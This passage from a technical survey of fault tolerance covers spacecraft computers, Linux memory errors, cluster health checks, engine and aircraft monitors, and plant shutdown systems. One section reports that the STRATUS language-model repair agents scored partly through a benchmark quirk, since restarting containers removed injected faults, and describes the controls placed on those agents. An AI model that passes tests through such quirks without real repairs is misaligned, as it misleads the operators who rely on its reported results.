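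| What remained critical | Repair processor, buses and power switches | Executive software, including clock synchronisation |

Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, treat it as a general principle that designers can make the unprotected part of a fault-tolerant system as small as they like by combining different kinds of redundancy, but can't eliminate it.

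In STAR it was hardware. All the units shared the two buses, so a short circuit there could stop every unit, including the spares. A power switch that failed to open would leave a faulty unit connected. The designers protected both with redundant components and built the switches to open after most internal failures. In 1971 they were still looking for better ways to make the buses and switches immune to faults.

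SIFT had several buses and no central repair unit, so no single piece of hardware was critical in the same way. But every processor ran the same executive software, and a mistake in it could make all the copies fail together. The designers knew of no satisfactory way to estimate the probability of such a mistake. They assumed it was zero when calculating reliability, so they had to prove mathematically that the software was correct.

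By 1978 the SIFT team had proved the central property for a simplified model of the system. As long as the number of unhandled failures stayed within a set limit, every healthy processor would produce correct results for its critical tasks. The team had not yet shown that the synchronisation methods, program, compiled code and hardware behaved as the model required. The model also left out the global executive's diagnosis and assumed that every processor on the list of detected failures really had failed, so the proof didn't cover the rules for deciding which unit was faulty. The machine wasn't finished, and the team was running the software on a simulator with injected faults. They planned to have an engineering model by mid-1979.

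Moving a job from hardware into software could make it harder to get right, as happened with clock synchronization. SIFT had no central clock, whose failure could have stopped the whole system. Instead, its processors adjusted their own clocks to one another. In the traditional method, each of three clocks adopts the middle of the three readings. Suppose clock A reads 100 microseconds and clock B reads 102, while a faulty clock C appears as 99 to A and as 103 to B. Each healthy clock's own reading is then the middle one, so neither is adjusted, and A and B drift apart until the system fails. SRI's researchers proved that no method works for three clocks if one can misbehave in any way. SIFT therefore needed at least four clocks and the same kind of exchange that protects sensor readings against Byzantine faults.

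SIFT's votes depend on most of its processors being healthy, so neither a proof nor correct software would protect it if lightning disturbed several at once. The design study proposed shielding, optical data links, an automatic restart and a protected memory for the most important values. It also required a check before take-off that all units, or perhaps all but one, were free of faults. During flight, test programs would exercise circuits that normal work didn't use, so that hidden faults had less time to accumulate.

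## Divisions among hardware, operating systems and cloud services today

STAR and SIFT each came from a single design team, whereas a current server combines a processor, firmware, an operating system and cluster software, often from different suppliers. Each layer can detect errors and order some kind of recovery, so the division of detection, diagnosis and recovery depends partly on which company supplied which layer.

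### One memory error on a server

If two bits flip in one word of a server's memory, the usual error-correcting code detects the error but can't correct it. The operating system then has to deal with the page (a block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes) that contains the word. *hwpoison*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the basic response, which is to declare the page "poisoned", kill the processes associated with it and stop using it, though the loss depends on what the page held.

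| Content of the page | What Linux does | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Retires the page | 4 kilobytes of memory |
| An unmodified copy of part of a file | Retires the page and reads the file again when a program needs it | 4 kilobytes of memory |
| A program's own data | Retires the page and sends the program a signal that kills it unless it has code to handle the signal | Usually the program |
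| Data of the operating system's core, the kernel | Usually halts the machine if a processor tries to use the data | Everything running on the server |

The kernel's response also depends on when the error is found. If the hardware finds it in the background, no program has used the bad data yet, so the kernel can safely ignore an error it cannot handle. If a program is about to read the data, the kernel can kill that program. A program can also ask for an early warning signal and, according to the Linux kernel documentation, choose which of its threads receives it. A database could use the warning to discard the damaged part of its cache and keep running.

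Linux can also retire a memory page before the page loses any data. A monitoring program counts the errors the hardware corrected and asks the kernel to retire a page that produces too many. The comments in *memory failure*, part of the kernel's source code, call this "soft offline" and note that it kills no processes.

The kernel doesn't check whether an uncorrectable memory error was transient. Its command for returning a page to use works only after a simulated error, and the first real memory failure disables the command. Treating every error as permanent would soon use up a spacecraft's spare computers, but on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory it removes only a tiny fraction of the total.

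### Should firmware or the operating system see the error first?

On many servers, the manufacturer's firmware handles hardware errors before Linux does. The hardware interrupts the operating system and starts the firmware, which examines the error, writes a report and hands control back. UEFI Forum's *Firmware First Error Handling*, part of a standard for the interface between firmware and operating systems, describes this as useful for working around known hardware defects and containing errors. The manufacturer also knows the board's layout, so its firmware can identify the memory module that a technician should replace.

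One objection is that the interrupt suspends normal work while the firmware runs. *Use Cases for CXL RAS Firmware-First Error Handling* (Harapanahalli, 2025) lists the effect of this delay on performance as a topic for CXL, a way of attaching extra memory to a server.

Linux developers have objected more strongly to the way firmware (the BIOS) classifies errors. In *acpi*, a set of proposed changes to Linux, Gagniuc (2018) complained of a "culture amongst BIOS teams to want to crash the OS" when the firmware can't handle an error. The firmware does this by marking the error as "fatal", which makes Linux halt. In the same discussion, Alex (2018) wrote that firmware developers had tested on old versions of Windows and other systems that crashed on these errors, and so assumed that every system would.

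*Fixing the GHES driver vs not causing issues in the first place*, a 2019 message to Linux developers, describes the damage this caused during tests of removing drives from a running Dell server. Pulling a drive out slowly or at an angle can cause errors on its connection. The firmware reported such an error as fatal, Linux halted, and the crash destroyed an unrelated mirrored pair of disks.

The label "fatal" combines a diagnosis with a recovery instruction. The firmware had evidence about the connection, but only Linux had a record of which programs were using the drive. It would make more sense for the firmware to report the faulty part and the type of error, and for Linux to choose the response. The exception is an error that may already have corrupted the kernel, because then Linux can't be relied on to choose correctly.

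### ARINC 653: a response table written before the flight

Airliner computers often run several applications from different suppliers, some far more critical than others. ARINC 653, a standard first published in 1996, describes an operating system that gives each application its own partition, with a fixed amount of memory and processor time. A fault in one partition should not spread to another, so each partition is a fault containment region for software faults.

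The standard also specifies a health monitor. Before the flight, engineers fill in tables that assign each type of error to the process, the partition or the whole computer, which the standard calls a module. The tables also fix the response at the partition and module levels. A simplified configuration might look like this:

| Error | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A flight-planning process misses its deadline | Process | The application's error handler restarts the process |
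| The application tries to write outside its own memory | Partition | The operating system restarts the partition |
| The power supply begins to fail | Module | The operating system shuts the computer down |

At the process level, the application's developers write the error handler, since they know what the process does. The handler has priority over every other process in its partition but has no authority outside it. If the handler itself fails, the error moves up to the partition level.

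When the handler stops a process, that process may be temporarily blocking all others in its partition from running. The standard's stop command therefore also removes the block, which would otherwise leave the rest of the application unable to run.

Engineers can review and test every response in advance, which suits certification, but a table can't take account of unexpected evidence. The shutdown rule on Ariane 501 was also fixed in advance, and it was wrong for the fault that occurred. A mistake in the standard could affect many operating systems at once. *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) translated all 57 of the standard's services into a mathematical model and found three errors and three incomplete rules. The errors were in process management and communication, not in health monitoring.

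### Restarting components that share no memory

In most operating systems, device drivers run inside the kernel, so a bug in a network driver can corrupt any part of the system. MINIX 3, a research system from the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, runs each driver as a separate process with its own memory and few permissions. A program called the reincarnation server starts and monitors the drivers. It replaces a driver that exits, performs an illegal operation or stops answering heartbeat requests, and certain other components can report a misbehaving driver. A script sets the recovery policy, such as waiting longer before each new restart attempt.

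A driver loses its in-memory state when it restarts, so other components have to handle its unfinished requests. After a disk driver restarts, the file system repeats those requests, which is safe because writing the same block twice gives the same result. Repeating a request to a printer could print the page twice, so MINIX lets the application decide whether to repeat it.

In 2007 the developers reported injecting more than 12,500 faults into a network driver on a simulated computer, causing 347 detectable failures. The driver found an inconsistency and stopped itself in 226 cases, the processor caught an illegal operation in 109, and heartbeats revealed the other 12. MINIX recovered from all 347. On real hardware it recovered from more than 99%, but in a few cases the faulty driver had left the network card in a state that only a full reset could clear. In a 2009 study, the developers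 injected 3.4 million faults into four network drivers without crashing the operating system. The one hang appeared to come from the hardware. These are strong results for containment, but the 100% recovery rate covers only detectable failures, not drivers that kept running and gave wrong results. The reincarnation server also can't restart itself or the kernel.

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone equipment, applies a similar idea inside applications. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that communicate through messages instead of shared memory. A supervisor process receives a signal when one of its workers terminates, and restarts either that worker alone or a group of workers that depend on one another. If the number of restarts exceeds a limit, by default one in five seconds, the supervisor stops all its workers and itself, and the supervisor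 above it takes over.

Erlang's separation is weaker than MINIX's in one respect. The hardware enforces the boundaries between MINIX drivers, while all the processes in an Erlang program usually run inside one operating system process. If a C library loaded into that process writes to the wrong address, it can crash the workers and supervisors together. Supervisors also react only when a worker terminates, so they don't detect one that is stuck in a loop.

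A single restart manager is a critical component. *Quest-V* (Li, Danish and West, 2011) avoids relying on one by running a separate kernel on each processor core, each with its own monitor. The monitor is not involved in normal operation, but takes control when its kernel tries to access forbidden memory. It can then repair the failed driver locally or have another kernel provide the service. The kernels can't alter the tables that restrict their memory access, but they share some driver data, through which faults can spread.

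### CrowdStrike: a monitor in the kernel

The security company CrowdStrike sells a monitor called Falcon, unrelated to the failure detector of the same name. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can start early, observe other programs closely and resist malicious software that tries to switch it off.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike distributed new data for its monitor, Falcon, to use in detecting attacks. According to the company's root cause analysis, the data required 21 input values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Trying to read the twenty-first made Falcon read past the end of the list. In an ordinary program, this error would probably have crashed only that program, but in the kernel it crashed Windows. Falcon started again at each reboot, so many computers crashed repeatedly.

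CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start were unable to download the correction. Staff had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after looking up a disk encryption key. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

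Falcon did not need the authority to halt Windows, but it had that power because it ran in the kernel. Moving a monitor out of the kernel limits the damage a faulty monitor can do, but also makes the monitor easier to attack. If a monitor outside the kernel crashes, the computer keeps running without protection, which may also be a problem.

Microsoft has since worked on both containment and recovery. In June 2025 it announced a private preview of tools that let security companies run their products outside the kernel, but it did not ban kernel drivers. It also required companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. If a computer can't start, a feature released in 2025 called quick machine recovery lets it connect to Microsoft from recovery mode and download a fix, so recovery doesn't depend on a working copy of Windows.

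### Clusters: restart the program or report the machine?

Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of machines, lets an application's developer define a liveness probe, such as a request to a web page. By default, an agent on each machine sends the request every ten seconds and restarts the application's container after three failures in a row. The agent both detects the problem and orders the recovery, without diagnosing the cause. If a container fails a readiness probe, Kubernetes only stops sending it new requests.

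The choice of probe matters when applications depend on one another. Suppose 50 web servers each query a shared database as part of their liveness probe. If the database fails, Kubernetes restarts all 50 healthy servers. The restarts can't repair the database and may overload it when it returns. If the query were in a readiness probe instead, the servers would keep running and could resume work as soon as the database recovered. A readiness probe can still remove too much capacity, as health checks did in the AWS outage of October 2025.

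Kubernetes offers a tool called node problem detector for faults in the machines themselves. It looks for signs such as a stuck kernel or a disk that no longer accepts writes, and publishes what it finds, but doesn't repair anything. Another controller, which the cluster's operator chooses, can read the report and move work off the machine. A false report does no damage by itself, and the controller can limit how many machines it removes at once. If nobody has installed such a controller, the report has no effect.

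*'Mutual Watch-dog Networking'* (Ammendola, Biagioni and colleagues, 2013) proposed the same split for supercomputers. In its design, each machine's main processor and network processor check each other. Each regularly writes its status and marks it valid, and the other reads the status and marks it invalid. The writing interval is shorter than the reading interval, so a status that is still invalid at the next reading means that the processor that writes it has stopped. If the main processor fails, the network processor reports the failure through neighbouring machines. If both fail, the neighbours report a dead connection. All reports go to a supervisor that chooses the response. The paper calls the supervisor critical but leaves its design open, so it doesn't explain how the hardest decision would be made.

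### Repair during large training jobs

Quick repair is unusually valuable when training a large language model, because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work in step and one faulty machine can hold up the rest. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust, which divides fault handling between the training machines and a controller outside the training job. An agent on the training machines collects measurements and runs diagnostic tests. The controller decides what to do, and because it runs outside the job, it can still act when the job has crashed.

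| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A clear fault in one machine, such as a missing GPU | Replace the machine immediately |
| A network alert | Replace the machine if alerts recur, for example twice in five minutes |
| A crash without a clear cause | Pause the job and test the machines |
| All tests pass | Assume a transient fault and restart |
| The job fails again | Return to an earlier version of the training code |
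| The job still fails | Repeat part of the training on small groups of machines |

In 19 large jobs, replacing machines based on routine checks resolved 33% of failures, restarting 23%, and reverting to older code 9%. Only 1% of failures needed the group tests.

Those tests find a faulty machine by grouping the machines in two different ways. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, sometimes calculates wrongly. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and repeats the training in each group. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are enough if only one machine is faulty and the error recurs in both.

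When a job hangs without an error message, ByteRobust compares what the program is doing on each machine. Most healthy machines should be at the same point, so the system looks for the ones that differ and removes the whole group they belong to. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, a group might contain eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. ByteRobust removes the healthy ones too because thousands of GPUs would sit idle while it identified the faulty ones. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing later showed that two were defective. It backs up each machine's training state outside that machine's group, so that removing a group doesn't destroy both copies.

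Wan and colleagues report that a three-month job using ByteRobust on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training, leaving about three days for all interruptions. ByteRobust detected a dead network card in 30 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the usual timeout. Recovery from the most common type of GPU software error took an average of 93 seconds, compared with 518 seconds using the targeted stress tests of earlier systems. Cases where the calculation produced invalid numbers still took 71 minutes on average.

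ByteRobust keeps spare machines that have already passed their tests ready to take over. For a job on 1,024 machines, it keeps four spares, based on a calculation that assumes machines fail independently. A network switch failure can remove 32 machines at once, and the job then has to wait for more replacements.

Diagnostic tools remain a weak point. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's test for faulty GPUs found only 70% of those that silently corrupted data. In another case, running the test slowed down training because it removed a setting that held the GPUs at a fixed speed.

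### STRATUS: separate AI agents with an undo

ByteRobust follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. STRATUS, a system for cloud services (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), uses language models to choose repairs. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, and both can only read the system's state. A mitigation agent may change the system, and an undo agent reverses changes that don't work. Ordinary program code controls which agent runs next and prevents the mitigation and undo agents from acting at the same time.

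The mitigation agent works in batches of at most 20 commands. Before each batch, it records the system's state and a severity score based on alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is no higher after the batch, the changes stay; otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one example from Chen and colleagues, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, installing a faulty program version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

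STRATUS rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file instead of deleting it. Its guarantee against making service worse holds only between batches of commands, so service may still get worse while a batch is running. The guarantee also requires a perfect undo, and no rollback can recall a payment or an email that has left the system. If the alerts miss a gray failure, the severity score may be misleading, and STRATUS may keep a change that has hurt users.

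With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 failures in a test suite called AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the best alternative. In a second suite, ITBench, it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), while the suite's own agent succeeded 9% of the time. Undoing failed attempts before retrying was important, since STRATUS solved only 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with a single attempt and 3 when it retried without undoing the previous one. But in eight ITBench problems it benefited from a quirk of the test, because restarting the affected containers removed the injected fault, while a real misconfiguration would have survived the restart.

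*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of STRATUS's designers, retested STRATUS on 90 problems with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no distracting minor faults, STRATUS repaired 79% of the failures and both diagnosed and repaired 55%. It did both for 64% of the problems taken from older suites but only 18% of those with new kinds of failure, such as hardware faults and several faults at once. When the researchers made disk reads fail intermittently, STRATUS and Claude Code, a general coding agent, attributed the failures to the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

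A repair did not always need a correct diagnosis. STRATUS fixed 89% of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of those it had not, sometimes by recognising a symptom and sometimes by trying again. Restoring service this way is useful, but the fault may remain.

Claude Code, a single agent using the same model as STRATUS, correctly diagnosed and repaired 61% of the failures, compared with 55% for STRATUS's separate agents. With distracting faults added, the figures were 54% and 40%, so there is no evidence here that separate agents do the work better. STRATUS's clearer advantage is control, since its diagnosis agent can't change the system even if its diagnosis is wrong.

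Few AI systems for running cloud services have the authority to make changes. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 of them. Fourteen advised human operators, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in a live service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found large reported savings in diagnosis time at several companies, including a 77% cut over six months with one system. All the production figures came from the companies that had built the agents. One agent caused errors itself, at a rate of 7.1%.

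## Independent monitors that can stop vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants

When automatic recovery goes wrong in a data centre, it usually causes data loss or a longer outage, but a malfunctioning car engine, airliner or chemical plant can injure people within seconds. Engineers therefore often add a monitor that can stop the machine or override its normal controller without relying on that controller. The monitor's effectiveness depends largely on what it shares with the controller.

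### Three levels of checks in an engine controller

In most modern cars, sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and a computer uses an electric motor to set the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. A fault in the computer could therefore make the car accelerate by itself. According to an engineer's blog post, *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen compared their defences against such faults, found them nearly the same, and agreed on a standard.

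The standard has three levels. Level 1 controls the engine and checks its own sensors. Level 2 is a separate, simpler calculation on the same processor. It works out how much torque (turning force) the driver's pedal position permits and compares that with an estimate of what the engine is producing. Level 3 includes a separate monitoring chip that tests the processor and can switch off the power stage, the circuit that drives the throttle motor.

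Suppose the processor's multiplication circuit fails just as the driver lifts off the accelerator. The engine should produce 20 newton-metres of torque.

| Level | What it does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns the pedal position into a throttle setting | It calculates 180 newton-metres and opens the throttle. The two pedal sensors agree, so its own checks find nothing |
| 2 | Compares the permitted torque with the estimated torque | It uses the same broken multiplier and calculates a permitted torque of 190, so it raises no alarm |
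| 3 | Sends the processor questions that it can answer only by running a set of test calculations | The answers are wrong. After several of them, the chip cuts the power stage, and springs nearly close the throttle |

Level 2 would have caught a simpler fault, such as a program overwriting only level 1's torque value. It would still have calculated a permitted torque of 20, detected that the engine was producing far more, and cut the power itself. Level 2 does not detect the broken multiplier because both levels run on the same processor.

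The monitoring chip checks only that the processor still calculates correctly and runs the level 2 program in the right order. It has no data on the pedal's position. This keeps the chip cheap, but level 3 can't detect a mistake in the design of level 2, because a healthy processor will run a wrong formula without error. If both pedal sensors fail in the same plausible way, none of the levels is likely to detect it.

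The chip can also fail, so the processor occasionally gives it a wrong answer on purpose and checks that the chip counts it as an error. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, another engineer's introduction, also lists a test of the shut-off path every time the controller powers up. Without this test, a switch that could no longer cut the power might go unnoticed until it was needed.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle control

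Toyota introduced electronic throttle control in the Camry with the 2002 model year. After years of complaints that Toyotas accelerated by themselves, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes a main processor that controls the throttle and a second one that monitors it. Both must agree before the throttle motor gets power. Without power, springs return the valve to 6.5 degrees from fully closed. When the pedal sensors indicate that the driver has released the accelerator, the system also limits the engine to 2,500 revolutions a minute by cutting fuel. A milder response, "limp home" mode, restricts the throttle but lets the car keep moving, because a stranded car can also be dangerous.

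The team searched more than 280,000 lines of software for a way to open the throttle without the driver and found none. They also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no car accelerated. Complaints had not risen consistently when Toyota introduced the new throttles, though they did rise with publicity.

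In one pedal, a tin whisker, a thin metal crystal that can grow from a tin-plated surface, had connected the signals of the two pedal sensors. In tests with the same fault, a driver who pressed the pedal slowly could sometimes reach full throttle without triggering limp home mode. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, but a particular second fault could in theory have opened it. NASA found no sign in the warranty records that this was happening on the road.

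NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, left out this caveat. IEEE Spectrum quoted him as saying there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

NASA had not ruled out a malfunction in the main processor that would open the throttle, keep the engine running normally and go undetected by the monitor. Michael Barr, a software consultant whose team had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months, later described how this could happen. He testified for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a 2007 crash that injured the driver and killed her passenger.

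Barr's slides for the trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, focused on one of the 24 tasks on the main processor, which he called Task X. Task X calculated the throttle angle from the pedal position and contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described, including the fuel cut. A different task drove the motor, so if Task X stopped, the throttle could stay at the last angle the motor task had received, and the fail-safes would have stopped too. In Barr's view, this put throttle control and its protection in the same fault containment region, although NASA had described the fail-safes as multiple independent safety features.

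The operating system used one bit per task to record whether it was active, so one flipped bit could stop a task. Barr reported that neither a second copy nor an error-correcting code protected these bits, although Toyota had told NASA that the memory had error correction. Toyota had also told NASA that the program used at most 41% of its stack, a memory area for temporary data that can overwrite other data if it overflows. Barr calculated a maximum of 94%, before counting functions that call themselves.

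The watchdog timer offered little protection because a routine that ran at every clock tick reset it even if most tasks had stopped. Vehicle tests covered the failure of each of the 24 tasks, and 15 of these failures went undetected at least once. Eight of those 15 tasks controlled the spark plugs, and their failure would not open the throttle. The failure of Task X was more serious. In one test of it, with cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the car exceeded 90 and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

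The monitor was on a separate chip, but most of its checks compared the throttle with the command from the main processor. Once Task X stopped, that command no longer reflected what the driver wanted. One other check used the brake pedal. Cummings, a software engineer writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), explains that if the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X stopped, the monitor would force the throttle to idle about 200 milliseconds later and stall the engine after another three seconds.

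In Barr's account, the driver must therefore have already been pressing the brake when the task stopped and never fully released it. Barr considered this plausible because many drivers who pump their brakes don't lift their foot completely. Koopman (2014), another expert for the plaintiffs, pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open during braking.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of the regulator, reports that Toyota later settled more than 250 death and injury cases. Settlements and a civil verdict are weak evidence about software, however. Cummings called Barr's theory of the crash "not credible", but he hadn't seen the source code, and several carmakers hired his company after he had reviewed the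 trial.

NHTSA wasn't persuaded either. Its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) attributes most complaints of sudden acceleration at low speed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, the same explanation the regulator gave for similar complaints about other makes in the 1980s. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015) reported that the regulator's research centre, Toyota and the computer's maker were all unable to reproduce an overload that Barr said would make the throttle stick. But the petition concerned a Corolla with a computer and software from a different supplier. NHTSA wrote in the Federal Register (2016) that nobody, including the consultants who had called the software defective, had identified a specific and reproducible mechanism for unintended acceleration.

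Nobody has shown that Task X ever stopped in a customer's car on the road. Barr acknowledged that he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty, and said that restarting the car erased the evidence. NASA had also found no way to recover the software's state from before an incident. So failing to reproduce such a fault doesn't rule it out, but it also doesn't support a particular explanation of the crash.

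The criticism of the design doesn't depend on what caused the crash. A protective function should keep running when the function it protects stops, and the vehicle tests indicate that on this car both could stop together. Barr proposed that the monitor chip reset the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. The chip already had the necessary signals, and the brake pedal would have given it evidence of what the driver wanted without passing through Task X.

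### Command and monitor halves in aircraft computers

A car that loses engine power can usually roll to the side of the road, but an airliner in flight can't switch off its controls, so its monitor removes one computer and lets another take over. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, write that electronic flight controls typically have to keep working after two failures.

Airbus divides each of its main flight control computers into a command half and a monitor half, each with its own processor. Both calculate where a control surface, such as the elevator on the tail, should be, but only the command half moves it. If their results differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself from that surface and another takes over. As with the paired processors on a Stratus board, the switch doesn't require diagnosing which half is wrong.

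Separate teams write the software for the two halves, an example of design diversity. Hitt and Mulcare considered such precautions essential, because common-cause failures had replaced physical hardware faults as the main threat to safety-critical systems. But separate programs can still use the same input data and be written from the same specification.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values marked as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report found that the unit had sometimes attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, so an altitude could be labelled as an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large.

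The flight control computers were designed to ignore such spikes. If one unit's value suddenly differed from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They rejected the unit permanently only if the disagreement lasted longer than a second. The table shows how two short spikes could get through.

| Time | Angle of attack from the faulty unit | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
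| 0 s | 50.6° (first spike) | Ignores the spike and uses the earlier value of about 2° |
| 0.5 s | 2° | Still uses the earlier value |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | Returns to current data and accepts the spike |

The computer responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down sharply, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. The dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew, 12 people seriously. The pilots landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

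Comparing the two halves couldn't prevent the dive. Both received the same readings and filtered them by the same rule, so a monitor half that was working correctly would have calculated the same command. Writing the program twice protects against programming mistakes, but this mistake was in the algorithm the programmers were given.

The rule worked in almost all situations. Investigators knew of only three cases of this fault in more than 128 million hours of operation of that type of unit, and only the one on flight 72 led to a dive. They never found what triggered the fault. Using the middle of the three values would have excluded the spikes without a timer. A monitor could also have used different evidence, since an airliner's angle of attack can't rise by almost 50 degrees in an instant without a large change in its motion. Airbus later changed the algorithm.

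### Simplex: handing over while recovery is still possible

Another approach is to give the backup a simpler job than the main controller. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine because it performs best, although nobody can verify it completely. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches control between the complex controller and a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can verify. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example, since its new flight control program had a backup based on the older, proven control rules of the 747.

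The decision module only has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over, not whether the complex controller's calculations are correct. This protects against bugs that nobody anticipated, as long as the switch happens while the simple controller can still recover.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can do nothing but brake, at 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which is 25 metres. Switching at 25 metres is too late, though, because the decision module checks only at intervals and the complex controller might accelerate in between. If the time between checks is *T*, the speed is *v*, the greatest acceleration is *a* and the braking rate is *b*, the complex controller may stay in charge only if the distance to the wall is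 at least

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. With an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 27.8 metres if checks occur every tenth of a second and 54.6 metres if they occur every second. A slow decision module must therefore intervene much earlier, and it will more often take over from a complex controller that was about to brake anyway.

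Many machines don't have a simple stopping distance. A pole balanced on a moving cart, for example, may be recoverable at a large angle if it is swinging back up, but not if it is falling. Sha combined measurements such as the pole's angle and speed into a single number, V(*x*) = *x*ᵀP*x*, where *x* is the list of measurements and P is a table of weights. Engineers choose P so that V always falls while the simple controller is in charge. They scale V so that every state with V ≤ 1 is within the machine's limits, such as the length of the track and the strength of the motor. A machine that starts inside this region stays inside it under the simple controller, so the decision module has to switch to that controller before V reaches 1.

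The guarantee depends on the model of the machine. On ice, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need about 67 metres to stop, so a limit calculated for a dry road would trigger braking far too late. False sensor readings like those on flight 72 could also mislead the decision module. The complex controller must not be able to overwrite the simple controller's memory or block its access to the motors. In 2009 Sha and colleagues described a version with the simple controller and decision module on separate hardware, so a crash of the main computer or its operating system couldn't stop them.

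### Why plants keep protection apart from control

In a nuclear or chemical plant, the control system makes constant small adjustments to keep temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. The protection system shuts the process down, and acts only when a measurement crosses a limit. US nuclear regulations require enough separation between the two that if any single control component fails, even one shared with the protection system, the protection system still meets its reliability and redundancy requirements. Standards for chemical and oil plants also call for independence between the two systems.

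The main reason is that protection is often needed because the control system has failed. If a tank's level sensor sticks at half full, the controller keeps the inlet open and the tank overfills. A protection system that uses the same sensor gets the same reading and does nothing.

Sharing a sensor between the controller and the protection system can greatly increase risk. If the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the protection system independently fails on one demand in a thousand, an accident occurs about once in 10,000 years. But if a shared sensor causes a tenth of the control failures and disables the protection each time, an accident occurs about once in 100 years. Improving the rest of the protection system would barely change that figure.

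Separation also helps engineers keep the protection system simple. Operators often adjust control software to improve output, while protection has a few fixed functions that engineers can test thoroughly and rarely need to change. Designers can also make a loss of power trigger the shutdown. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so cutting the current lets the rods fall and stops the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat at first, at several percent of full power, so the reactor reaches a safe state only if cooling continues.

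Separate equipment provides protection only if it works. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in December 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The switch was already out of action for a reason unrelated to the gauge's fault, and nothing in normal operation revealed this. The power-up test in an engine controller addresses the same problem.

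### Triton: an attack on a shutdown system

Plant designers traditionally worried about broken parts and mistakes, and a separate protection system is a good defence against both. In 2017 attackers targeted the protection system itself at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's emergency shutdown controllers and tried to install their own software, later known as Triton, on the controllers.

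Each controller had three processors that checked one another. These checks give little protection against a program change that the controller accepts as legitimate, because all three processors receive the change. The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that some controllers had detected a mismatch between their processors' programs and shut down part of the plant. The attackers probably hadn't intended the shutdown, since it led the owner to investigate and exposed them.

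Disabling a shutdown system doesn't cause an accident by itself, because the control system may still keep the process within its limits. An accident can follow if an attacker also manipulates the controls, or if an ordinary fault occurs while the protection is missing. FireEye thought the attackers were probably seeking the ability to cause physical damage, because they kept trying to reprogram the controllers when they could have stopped the plant by simpler means.

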